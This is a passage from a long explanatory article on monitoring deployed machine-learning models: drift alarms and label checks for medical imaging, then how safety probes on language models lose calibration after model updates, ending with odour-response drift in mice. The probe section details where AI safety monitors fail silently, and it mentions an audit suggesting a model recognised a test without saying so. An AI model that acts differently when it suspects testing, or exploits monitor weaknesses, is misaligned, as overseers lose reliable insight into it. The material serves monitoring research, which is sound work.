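Regulators of medical AI have not yet settled on an equivalent of the daily gas test or the drift limits for chimney monitors. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked manufacturers, hospitals and others which measurements they used, what prompted them to investigate further, and how they responded when performance fell. The FDA noted that many AI devices had been evaluated mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which were not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. It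 took comments until December 2025 and stated that the document was not guidance.

Other schemes are voluntary or have yet to take effect. In June 2026, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a voluntary certificate for the responsible use of AI. The certificate's standards include monitoring and validating safety performance, according to the trade publication HIT Consultant. The European Union's AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to monitor the systems' performance in use, but lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

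Finlayson and colleagues recommend that each hospital appoint a committee to oversee its AI models and give clinicians an easy way to report doubts. They also suggest running a model silently in a new setting before anyone relies on it. The London mammography trial did this, so the excess call-backs did not lead to unnecessary appointments for any of the women.

### The failures that nobody reports

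The London model and the sepsis model both attracted attention because they flagged too many people. Staff are less likely to notice a model that flags too few, because missed cases don't interrupt their work as false alarms do. Suppose that 100 deployed models lose accuracy, and that 50 start to raise too many alarms while the other 50 start to miss cases. Staff might notice 40 of the first group but only 5 of the second. If hospitals published every failure they noticed, the public record would contain 45 failures, and almost 90 per cent of them would involve too many alarms. Estimating the original 100 from those 45 would require knowing what share of each kind staff had noticed.

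The record is also limited by what gets published. University hospitals employ researchers who can write a paper about a failure. A factory that finds a fault in its inspection cameras, or a social network that finds its content filter has declined, can fix the problem without telling anyone. A lack of published cases from those industries would therefore not be evidence that their models are more stable.

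Automation can also remove the people who would have noticed a model's decline. When radiologists and a model read the same X-rays, a hospital can look for cases where they disagree. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that this check disappears once the model reports normal X-rays on its own. Reports of harm are unlikely to replace it, because hospitals and doctors report few of the problems they have with medical devices. The paper suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the model has classified as normal.

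A random sample can put an upper limit on the number of unnoticed errors, which a collection of reported failures can't do. If radiologists recheck a random 300 of the X-rays a model has cleared and find no mistakes, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that the model is wrong on fewer than about 1 per cent of all the X-rays it clears, provided the radiologists themselves missed nothing. If the model clears 10,000 X-rays a month, it could still be missing up to about 100 abnormalities in that time. To bring the limit down to 10, the radiologists would have to recheck about 3,000 X-rays without finding an error.

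## Tests of AI monitoring: which alarms catch a loss of accuracy

A hospital that rechecks hundreds of X-rays by hand learns how often its model is wrong, but the work is slow and expensive. Researchers have developed monitors that need fewer hand-checked labels, or none. These monitors measure different things, so they miss different failures.

| Monitor | What it measures | Labels it needs during use | What it can miss |
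|---|---|---|---|
| Input alarm | Whether new data differ from old data | None | Lost accuracy without a visible change in the data |
| Label-free estimate | The model's confidence, converted into an accuracy | None | Confident errors |
| Labelled spot check | Errors on recent cases | Some | Errors too rare to appear in the sample |
| Known-case injection | Errors on cases that staff insert into the live stream | Only those of the inserted cases | Problems that the inserted cases do not contain |

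### Input alarms

An input alarm relies on a two-sample test, which measures how surprising the difference between two sets of data would be if both came from the same source. Suppose the average brightness of 200 new X-rays differs by 3 units from that of 200 old ones. A program splits all 400 images at random into two groups of 200 and records the difference in average brightness, repeating this 999 times. If only four of the random splits give a difference of 3 or more, the p-value is (1 + 4)/(1 + 999), or 0.005. This is below the usual limit of 0.05, so the alarm sounds. With that limit, about one test in 20 will raise a false alarm when nothing has changed.

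Brightness alone would miss most changes, so real monitors compare many numbers for each image. In *Failing Loudly*, an early comparison that later work still builds on, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) tried several sets of numbers on small pictures of digits and objects. They added noise, rotated the pictures or removed some of the pictures in one category. The best method overall compared the probabilities a classifier gave each category for old and new pictures. The table shows how often it detected a change.

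| New images | Small changes | Medium changes | Large changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 21% | 54% |
| 100 | 14% | 38% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 66% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 54% | 76% | 100% |

Even with 10,000 images, the method missed almost half of the small changes. It also raised alarms over harmless changes. In one test, new pictures of the same objects from other angles set off the alarm but did not reduce the classifier's accuracy. The tests even found a difference between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right.

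Rabanser and colleagues suggest checking whether a change is harmful by labelling only the strangest new images. A second classifier learns to tell old images from new ones, and people label those it most confidently calls new. They had to label only 0.1% to 1% of the images. But a model's accuracy on the strangest cases can be much lower than its average, so a poor result is a reason to investigate but doesn't show how accurate the model is overall.

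### Chest X-rays during the first wave of COVID-19

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested input alarms on a real change. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group between 2016 and 2020, and a model for detecting 14 findings such as pneumonia. Their alarm compared 500 recent images with 500 earlier ones, using a compressed description of each image combined with the model's outputs.

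The alarm detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. The model's AUC, averaged over the findings, barely changed. A hospital tracking only AUC would therefore have missed the change in its patients. If it had treated the alarm as proof of failure, it would have withdrawn a model whose measured accuracy was stable.

The stable AUC is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Software extracted the correct labels from radiologists' written reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that a shift can distort such labels too. Averages also hide changes in the scores for individual findings. When the researchers artificially increased the share of patients from one hospital site, the average scores changed by less than 3 per cent, while the scores for individual findings were more likely to change.

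The alarm detected a 5 per cent increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but needed a 30 per cent increase in those over 65, and Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference. It detected an increase in male patients only when that increase reached 40 per cent and it had 4,000 images. With 500 images it never reacted. A small clinic might take months to collect 4,000 X-rays. The researchers also did not correct for repeated testing, so some alarms in a long series would occur by chance.

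### Changes that a model ignores

A more recent study distinguishes changes in the data from changes that matter to the model. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, including blur, noise and rotation, and ran them through two public classifiers. An alarm that monitored the classifiers' internal features sounded in 97 per cent of these tests, and one that monitored their outputs sounded in 52 per cent. On unaltered images, each alarm sounded in only one or two of 30 tests per classifier.

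In 22 of the 60 tests, the classifiers' probabilities matched the true frequencies better after the alteration. Because not every alteration did harm, the output alarm did not necessarily miss half of the failures.

Badea and colleagues also constructed changes that could not reduce accuracy. A classifier's last layer multiplies its internal features by fixed weights and adds the results, so different features can produce the same output. If an output equals 2a − b, for example, features of (3, 1) and (4, 3) both give 5. The researchers shifted the features in directions that left every output unchanged. The internal alarm sounded in all six tests and the output alarm in none. Two other types of network gave the same result.

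No signal predicted every kind of harm. The average change in the output probabilities best predicted a worse Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. This signal's typical error was less than half that of assuming the average harm. For a loss of AUC, however, its error was 1.6 times that of assuming the average, and a signal from the internal features did best. The main classifiers were also weak, with AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the researchers' own minimum of 0.75.

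In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) tested whether alarms miss real failures. They used three datasets on which models were known to lose accuracy: heart-disease records and tissue images, both from different hospitals, and a new collection of everyday pictures. Each monitor received 50 unlabelled cases and was allowed a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent.

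| Monitor | Failures missed: heart disease | Everyday pictures | Tissue images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of model outputs | 54% | 88% | 13% |
| Classifier trained to separate old from new data | 2% | 96% | 41% |
| Two-sample test with learned features | 73% | 95% | 31% |
| Detectron (disagreement between retrained models) | 18% | 17% | 4% |
| D3M (disagreement without retraining) | 31% | 26% | 1% |

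On the everyday pictures, the classifier that separated old from new data raised an alarm in only 4 per cent of tests. This was below the false-alarm rate allowed on unchanged data, so the classifier was useless there. Detectron and D3M did better because they look for cases on which slightly different versions of the model disagree. D3M, the researchers' own method, samples many versions of the model's last layer and compares their disagreement with the usual level on familiar data. D3M's results varied a lot between runs, especially on the heart disease data.

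D3M also raised few false alarms on hospital records from after 2018, on which a model that predicts deaths within 14 days had lost little or no accuracy. But Nguyen and colleagues can guarantee D3M's performance only under assumptions about the shift. Versions of a model trained on the same data can all agree on the same wrong answer.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Some methods estimate a model's accuracy without labels instead of raising an alarm. The simplest uses the model's average confidence as the estimate, but neural networks are often overconfident. Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence, in which they choose a confidence threshold before deployment so that the share of labelled test cases above it equals the model's accuracy. If the model is right on 80 per cent of the test cases, they set the threshold so that 80 per cent of those cases lie above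 it. If only 65 per cent of new cases later lie above it, the estimated accuracy is 65 per cent.

The two-sensor nose shows how this can go wrong. As before, the gap between the two readings represents confidence. A healthy nose has a gap of 2 for both gases and is always right, so any threshold below 2 fits, and the table uses 1.9.

| Sensitivity lost by sensor A | Gap for ethanol | Gap for acetone | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy |
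|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 40% | 0.4 | 2.8 | 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 1.2 | 3.6 | 50% | 50% |
| 100% | 2.0 | 4.0 | 100% | 50% |

The estimate falls too early, is briefly correct, and then returns to 100 per cent when sensor A is dead and the nose classifies every sample as acetone.

The method often works well on real images. Garg and colleagues tested it on pictures of 1,000 kinds of object and found an average error of 0.8 percentage points when other researchers had collected the new pictures, and 4.9 points when software had distorted them. Average confidence was off by 6.0 and 8.5 points, respectively. The errors grew when the new data contained unfamiliar subgroups, such as dog breeds absent from training. On four such datasets, the method was off by 7 to 18 points on average, and average confidence by 22 to 30. Garg and colleagues also describe a simple case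 in which the method overestimates accuracy, when the clearest examples of each category disappear from the new data.

Accuracy is the easiest quantity to estimate. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) compared four confidence-based methods, including Garg and colleagues', on 197 shifts in ordinary pictures and images of skin lesions. They then improved each method by adjusting confidence separately for each category.

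| Quantity | Average error, one adjustment for all categories | Average error, separate adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.6 points | 5.8 points |
| AUC | 9.2 points | 6.0 points |
| Recall | 20.4 points | 15.0 points |
| Precision | 31.2 points | 27.0 points |

A hospital that wants to know whether its model is finding fewer cancers needs the model's recall, the share of cancers it finds. An estimate that is typically 15 points off can't reveal a fall from 90 to 80 per cent. When the new data contained only the two rarest of ten categories, even the improved methods' estimates of accuracy were off by 22 points on average.

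The choice of reference matters too. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), average confidence became less reliable as the mix of predicted labels changed. A method that used the label frequencies from training as its reference did better, mostly staying within 0.1 of the true error rate. An error of 0.1 is still large enough to give an estimate of 90 per cent accuracy when the true figure is 80.

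Another approach is to train a second model to predict the first one's errors. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) describes a method that raises an alarm when cases with a high predicted error become significantly more common. The method depends on how well the second model predicts errors. Badea and colleagues built a simple version for their X-rays, but their predictors explained only 6 and 8 per cent of the variation in errors, too little for a fair test of the method.

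Garg and colleagues proved that all these estimates need some assumption about the shift. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), most research has assumed the source of the shift is known, but in practice a new population and faulty data can arrive together.

### Labelled checks under continuous watching

Labelled checks measure errors directly, so a harmless shift doesn't set them off. But the more often staff check the results, the more likely a false alarm becomes. A test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, run on a fresh batch every day for 30 days, has a 79 per cent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95³⁰).

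Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, solve this with limits that hold at every moment of the monitoring period. Their alarm sounds when

L > U + ε

where L is a lower limit on the model's current error rate, U is an upper limit on its original error rate, and ε is the increase that the operator will tolerate. With a setting of 5 per cent, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5 per cent, however often staff check. The method allows labels to arrive late and in batches, and it does not assume any particular kind of shift.

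In one test, Podkopaev and Ramdas fed distorted handwritten digits to a classifier in batches of 50 and set the tolerance at 10 percentage points. Only one distortion, which moved and skewed the digits, consistently harmed the classifier, although it looked like the mildest to a person. An input alarm could easily have flagged the wrong distortions.

The guarantee covers false alarms but not missed failures, and it requires many labels. Suppose the original error rate was 10 per cent, with an upper limit of 12.5 per cent, and the tolerance is 5 points. The alarm then sounds only when the lower limit on the current error rate exceeds 17.5 per cent. If the true rate has risen to 20 per cent, a lower limit calculated only once would typically need about 700 labelled cases to reach that threshold. A limit that holds at every moment is looser and needs more cases. With no tolerance, the limit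 calculated once would need about 77.

A long record of low error can also delay the alarm. For conditions that keep changing, Podkopaev and Ramdas test the average error since monitoring began. If the error rate is 10 per cent for 1,000 cases and then rises to 20 per cent, this average takes another 1,000 cases to reach 15 per cent. The operator can avoid the delay by regularly starting new tests, much as a cumulative-sum chart discards old good results. Some false alarms then become inevitable over a long period, and the operator can control only how far apart they are on average.

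Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of labels by adding machine-made ones. In its simplest form, their estimate is

error = machine-judged error on unlabelled cases + (true error − machine-judged error) on labelled cases

Suppose a second model checks 1,000 unlabelled answers and marks 12 per cent as wrong. On 100 cases with true labels, it marks 13 per cent as wrong, but 18 per cent actually are. The corrected estimate of the error rate is 12 + (18 − 13), or 17 per cent. This correction keeps the estimate right on average even if the second model is poor, and the false-alarm guarantee still holds. A good second model makes the estimate more precise, so the alarm can sound sooner. Zhang and colleagues report faster and more accurate monitoring than existing methods in tests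 on images, a language model and a telecommunications task.

### How many labels a check needs

For a single check with a fixed number of cases, a standard formula gives the number of labels:

n = [(1.645·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842·√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

Here p₀ is the old accuracy and p₁ the new one. The number 1.645 sets the false-alarm rate at 5 per cent, and 0.842 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall. For a fall from 90 to 80 per cent, n is (0.830/0.1)², or about 69.

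The same formula works for recall, but it counts only cases that really have the condition. If 2 per cent of patients have it, the hospital must label about 50 random cases to find one.

| Fall from 90% to | Labelled cases for accuracy | Random cases for recall at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69 | 3,450 |
| 85% | 253 | 12,650 |
| 88% | 1,471 | 73,550 |

Cancer screening is even harder to monitor. At the cancer rate in the London mammography trial described earlier, a sample containing 69 cancers would require about 8,800 women, nearly everyone in the trial.

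An input alarm can reduce some of this work by showing when to collect labels. Kore and colleagues recommend this where labels are slow or expensive to get. The hospital would still need some checks at fixed times, because the alarm can miss a real failure.

The sample must also match the current population. Suppose a model is right for 92 per cent of men and 80 per cent of women, and the hospital checks 90 men and 10 women each month because that was once its mix of patients. The measured accuracy is about 91 per cent. If nine patients in ten are now women, the true accuracy is about 81 per cent, but the measured accuracy is still 91. Kore and colleagues use a similar example to argue for input alarms even where labels are available.

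### Known cases in the live stream

Inserting known cases avoids the search for rare positives, and airport security already tests its officers this way. Many airport X-ray machines occasionally add a stored image of a weapon or other prohibited item to the picture of a passenger's bag. The machine records whether the officer notices it and then shows a message. Managers get a measured hit rate even though real weapons are rare, and officers get regular feedback.

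The practice can also improve the officers' performance, because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see and the fictional items make threats less rare. An AI model with fixed weights would not benefit in this way, because it does not become more likely to miss positives when they are scarce. Known cases can only be used to measure its performance.

The airport records show that the choice of cases strongly affects the result, because officers' hit rates depend on the angle of the item and how much other objects cover it. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* therefore recommends combining many results before judging an officer, and using a large library of items that represents what officers need to find. The records measure only responses to fictional items, so they do not show how many real ones get through.

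For AI, inserting two known positives a day would provide the 69 cases in five weeks, whereas random sampling would require 3,450 cases at a prevalence of 2 per cent. The hospital would have to mark the inserted cases so that staff don't mistake them for real patients. None of the comparisons above tested this method, so its rates of missed failures and false alarms in deployed AI are unknown.

Where a test case is inserted also determines which parts of the system it tests. A stored mammogram tests the receiving software, the model, the threshold and the staff who respond, but not the scanner. To test the scanner too, staff would have to scan a phantom, the kind of manufactured test object described earlier.

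### Objections and replies

Labels often arrive too late, as with missed cancers, and a valid test on old labels shows only that the model was failing when it read those cases. Hospitals can shorten the wait by asking specialists to reread a random sample of cases, though the specialists may miss the same cancers as the model. Hospitals can also insert test cases with known answers and score them immediately, and alarms that detect changes in the inputs can prompt an earlier review.

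Experts also disagree about the right answer. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026), two people labelled the same 650 X-rays and marked fluid around the lungs in 122 and 114 of them. After resolving their disagreements, they settled on 136. Two others working from the written reports found 92 and 93.

Monitoring is still possible with such disagreement, but it takes more cases. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and 5 per cent of the labels are wrong at random. A true fall in accuracy from 90 to 80 per cent then looks like a fall from 86 to 77, and the check needs about 106 cases instead of 69. A change of labellers is more dangerous, because it can look like a change in the model. The hospital can detect it by mixing some old cases into each new batch. If the labels for the old cases change, the labellers account for at least part of the apparent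 change in the model.

Treatment prompted by a model's warnings can make the model look less accurate than it is. Suppose a model warns of sepsis in 100 patients, 80 of whom would develop it without treatment. Doctors act on the warnings and prevent 40 cases. The records then show sepsis in only 40 of the 100, so half of the correct warnings count as false alarms. A hospital can reduce the problem by labelling what was true at the time of the warning, such as a confirmed infection, instead of what happened later. It could also withhold the warnings for a random group of patients and compare outcomes, but that is hard to justify once doctors believe the warnings help. Image models are less affected, since treatment after a scan doesn't change what the scan showed.

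Finally, an airport officer may come to recognise the stock images, which is another reason for a large library. A fixed AI model does not learn from the images it processes, but engineers may retrain it on live data that include the inserted cases, or adjust it until it passes them. The hospital should keep those cases out of training and regularly add new ones. If the model scores much better on the old cases than on new ones of similar difficulty, the old ones no longer measure how it handles real patients.

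## Experiments on internal concept detectors when the model changes

Developers can also monitor a language model with probes. A probe is a small classifier that detects a concept, such as "this request is harmful", from the numbers the model computes while it processes a text. Like any classifier, a probe can lose accuracy when the texts change. It can also do so when the developer retrains or replaces the model.

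### How a probe reads a concept

Most probes calculate

score = w·h + b

where h is a list of numbers, one for the activity of each unit in a chosen layer of the network. The probe multiplies each number by a weight from the list w, adds the results and adds a constant b. It flags the text if the score reaches a threshold. The two-sensor nose fits the same formula with w = (1, −1) and b = 0. Ethanol at (4, 2) scores 2, acetone at (2, 4) scores −2, and the threshold is 0. A unit can respond to several concepts, much as a sensor responds to several gases, so the probe relies on the whole pattern. In the model Llama-3.1-8B, that pattern has 4,096 numbers.

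If a new version of the network adds 1 to both units for every text, the two increases cancel with these weights and no score changes. Tsatsos (2026) points out in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that only movement along w affects the score. If the new version adds 1 to the first unit alone, every score rises by 1. Harmful requests still rank above harmless ones, so the AUC stays the same, but more harmless requests reach the threshold.

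### Probes on unfamiliar text

Probes can fail on new text even if the network stays the same. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that early probes for whether a statement is true failed on simple variations such as negation. They may have learned features that merely accompanied truth in their training data, just as the wind-tunnel classifiers learned the recording block instead of the gas. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) describes a similar problem in probes that estimate how well someone writes a foreign language. Their performance dropped by 37.9 per cent on new collections of texts, apparently because they relied on cues such as the language and the topic.

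In other cases the information is still present, but its relation to the model's internal activity has changed. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tested probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. Probes trained on one kind of task did much worse on another, especially when the answers were long, but new probes trained on each dataset still worked. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also reports that probes perform poorly on long texts and multi-turn conversations.

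A probe can still be more useful than the model's own confidence. *Legible Failures* (2026) used frozen probes to detect when a model had attached information from its prompt to the wrong name. The probes kept an average advantage of 0.10 over the model's confidence when the researchers changed the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of interfering information, although one of the six models had a result below zero.

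### What further training does to a probe

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for four concepts on two models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then updated the models without changing the probes. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, reduced the AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9 per cent of 840 tests. After fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, the AUC fell that far in 43 per cent of tests, and after fine-tuning combined with quantization, it did so in 54 per cent.

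The damage also depended on the concept. The table covers all the updates together:

| Concept | Median AUC before | Median change | Tests with a fall of 0.05 or more | Tests ending below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% | 28% |
| Harmful request | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% | 4% |
| High-stakes situation | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% | 4% |
| Request to refuse | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% | 0% |

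Some of the fine-tuning trained the models to remove personal information from text, which may partly explain the first row. Retraining the probes on the updated models recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost AUC. The updated models had therefore kept the information, but the old probes measured it along the wrong direction.

Tsatsos found much smaller losses after heavier training. He trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models, which have learned only to continue text, and applied them to two successors of each, a chat model and a model trained on reasoning written by a stronger model. The direction that separates unsafe from safe requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. If rotation by an angle θ were the only change, an old probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the gap between the two classes, or 87 per cent at 30 degrees. For the reasoning models, this formula predicted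 82 to 86 per cent, but the probes kept 88 to 98 per cent. Across all eight successors, the change in AUC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027.

The choice of layer may explain part of the disagreement. Duan averaged results over six fixed layers, while Tsatsos used a layer where the two classes were easy to separate. A third study, *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026), found almost no change in AUC at the best layer but falls of up to 0.11 at others. Duan's probes also used only the last token (word or word fragment) of each prompt, while the other two studies averaged over several tokens.

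A probe with a stable AUC can still perform poorly. In a second set of prompts, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless requests that sounded alarming, so they were reacting partly to alarming language.

### The right ranking with the wrong threshold

Shire and Kim set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 1 per cent of harmless prompts, then replaced the model and kept both the probe and the threshold. In 11 of 18 comparisons, the false-alarm rate at least doubled or fell to half or less. The AUC never changed by more than 0.0058. The table shows five of the comparisons:

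| Update | False-alarm rate, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat model | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first fine-tuned version | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2-7B to Qwen2.5-7B, chat models | 1.03 | 74% → 70% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| Mistral-7B chat model, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

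In the first row, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent, which users would soon notice. The last row is more worrying. The probe missed more than twice as many harmful prompts but raised fewer false alarms, so an operator could easily mistake the change for an improvement.

The Qwen result also shows that a network can undergo a large internal change without affecting a probe. *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (2025) found notable differences between the two Qwen generations in part of each layer's activity after fine-tuning both on the same mathematics data. Yet the probe's false-alarm rate hardly changed.

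A small shift in the scores can greatly change the share of harmless prompts flagged, because the threshold lies far in the tail of their distribution. If harmless prompts have normally distributed scores, a threshold that flags 1 per cent of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If an update raises every score by one standard deviation, the probe flags 9 per cent. If the spread also grows by 30 per cent, it flags 15 per cent.

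Shire and Kim tested whether such a shift and stretch could account for their results. They rescaled the old scores of harmless prompts to have the new mean and spread:

new score ≈ μ₁ + (old score − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

Here μ₀ and σ₀ are the old mean and standard deviation, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the new ones. In 57 of 63 tests, the formula reproduced the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5. With only the mean changed, it did so in 46. The two corrections resemble those for a gas sensor's baseline and sensitivity. The formula needs scores from the updated model, so it cannot predict the change in advance.

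Google has deployed probes to detect misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini. Shire and Kim do not claim that Google or anyone else keeps an old probe and threshold after replacing a model. Their results show the risk of doing this but don't measure how often it happens.

### Which checks noticed

An operator can keep the prompts used to set the threshold and run them through the new model. Shire and Kim compared five checks in 156 tests covering many layers. They counted an update as damaging if it at least doubled or at least halved the false-alarm rate.

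| Check | Damaging changes flagged | Other changes cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in AUC | 1.9% | 100% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 47.9% | More than 89.8% |
| Any difference in the distribution of scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| False-alarm rate estimated from mean and spread | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of stored harmless prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |

The confidence check missed more than half of the damaging changes. The test for any difference caught nearly all of them but also raised an alarm for almost half of the other changes, as input alarms did for medical images.

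Stored prompts can test a probe after the model changes because they pass through the new network, whereas a stored image can't test a hospital's scanner because it doesn't pass through the scanner again. Testing with only harmless prompts is like testing an electronic nose with only clean air. It measures the false-alarm rate, but the operator also needs known harmful prompts to find out what share of them the probe still catches.

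### Converting new activity into old

Duan repaired probes with a method much like direct standardization, which makes one electronic nose's readings resemble another's. He ran the same unlabelled texts through the old and new versions of a model, fitted a table of numbers that converts new activity into old, and applied the old probe to the converted activity. For 4,096 units, the table has about 16.8 million numbers, so fitting it takes a lot of data, but paired texts are much easier to collect than paired gas samples.

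The method repaired all 111 cases that needed it. Duan set a low standard, counting a repair as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70, but many results were much better. Probes for personal information started at an AUC of about 0.855, lost 0.13 to 0.15, and reached 0.853 to 0.861 after the repair. The repair failed when Duan deliberately mismatched the texts, so the table had captured a real correspondence between the two versions.

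Shire and Kim found that this kind of repair can still leave the threshold wrong. They tested two conversions on 27 sets of updates, keeping the old probe and threshold. With a ridge map, which can combine the units in any proportions but keeps its coefficients small, the false-alarm rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 sets. With a Procrustes map, which can only rotate or reflect the pattern, it was off by that much in 13. One possible reason is that fitted maps reproduce typical activity better than extreme activity, and a 1 per cent threshold depends on the extremes.

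Resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts was simpler and brought the average false-alarm rate to within 2 per cent of its target, but it did not always restore detection. With the reset threshold, the probe caught 35 per cent of harmful prompts after the Mistral update in the first row of the table, compared with 40 per cent before the update.

Repairs that use live traffic instead of stored prompts are affected by how much of that traffic is harmful. One such repair recalculates the average activity from live prompts and subtracts it. If half the training prompts were harmful but only 1 per cent of live prompts are, the two averages differ even without a model update, and the repair raises every score. In Shire and Kim's tests on one dataset, this repair produced five to ten times the intended number of false alarms.

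Another repair keeps the threshold at the same rank among all scores, much like the mammography correction described earlier. It worked while the share of harmful prompts stayed at 1 per cent. When that share rose to 5 per cent, the probe caught only 21 to 23 per cent of harmful prompts on the same dataset.

These maps all connect versions of the same model, whose units already correspond closely before any mapping. They are therefore weak evidence that a probe built for one company's model could work on another company's.

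### Classifiers on a provider's model

Many companies build classifiers on embeddings, lists of numbers that a provider's model returns for each text. If the provider changes the model, the customer can't inspect the new weights and may not know about the change. Shire and Kim cite a simulation by Sahoo and colleagues in which drifting embeddings reduced a toxicity classifier's AUC to chance while its confidence stayed high. The drift was artificial, so the result shows that silent failure is possible but not how often real updates cause it.

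They also describe a study of probes that predict errors in image and text models. Further training mostly moved all the scores up or down together, so the rankings stayed largely the same but the probabilities became unreliable. The study also proved that no correction based only on unlabelled scores can be right for every update. Garg and colleagues found a similar limit for accuracy estimates.

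Some updates cause obvious failures. Gemma-3's lists differ in length from Gemma-2's, so a probe built for Gemma-2 can't calculate a score. An update that keeps the same format is riskier for a customer because the old probe still returns scores, which may no longer be accurate. The customer would detect a loss of accuracy by regularly running labelled texts from before the update through the provider's model, including texts that the probe should flag.

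### Internal monitors at Anthropic

Interest in internal monitors has grown because written reasoning may reveal less as models improve. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic now runs production monitors that build on tools for translating a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

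*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. One language model turns a pattern of activity into a written description, and a second reconstructs the pattern from that description. The researchers train the two together to make the reconstruction match the original. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions suggested that the model had sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it.

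Both parts of the tool start as copies of the model they describe. After that model is updated, they would be applied to a network they had not been trained on, like a frozen probe. Developers would not need labels to measure how well the tool reconstructs the updated model's activity, but a close match would not prove that the written description is true.

### Drifting odour responses in the brain

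The brain's responses to smells can drift too. *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex* (Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues, 2021) describes recordings of neurons in the mouse piriform cortex, a region that many neuroscientists thought determined an odour's identity. In the 2020 preprint, the team reports following 379 neurons in six mice for 32 days. They trained a classifier on the activity in the first fifth of a second after a sniff. It identified 74 per cent of odours on the first day and 33 per cent on the last, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

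A classifier trained and tested on the same day worked nearly as well at the end, so the neurons still carried information about odours. Training on several earlier days did not help with later days. By contrast, an electronic nose that Kiselev and colleagues tested stayed accurate for years once its training data covered a winter.

The responses drifted by about 1 degree a day. The drift was slower for odours the mice smelled daily, at 0.4 degrees compared with 0.9 for unfamiliar ones, but it sped up again when the daily exposure stopped. Linking an odour to an electric shock did not slow the drift. The mice kept avoiding that odour while the response to it drifted, so they must still have had some way to recognise it.

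Other researchers have questioned how much of this drift comes from the neurons themselves. *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* points out that changes in running or alertness alter activity across much of the brain, and *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* argues that animals may also take in the same stimulus differently. Schoonover and colleagues had rejected changes in alertness as the cause because the differences they measured kept accumulating instead of varying around an average.

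The drift also seems to depend on the brain region. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* found relatively stable responses over months in the bulb, which passes signals to the piriform cortex. In people, *Tastes and retronasal odours evoke a shared flavour-specific neural code* found that a classifier for tastes did worse across days in the insula, with no significant loss for odours. According to *Adult-neurogenesis allows for representational stability and flexibility in early olfactory system*, drift in the piriform cortex has led to the idea that this region mainly links smells with other information, rather than serving as a primary sensory area.

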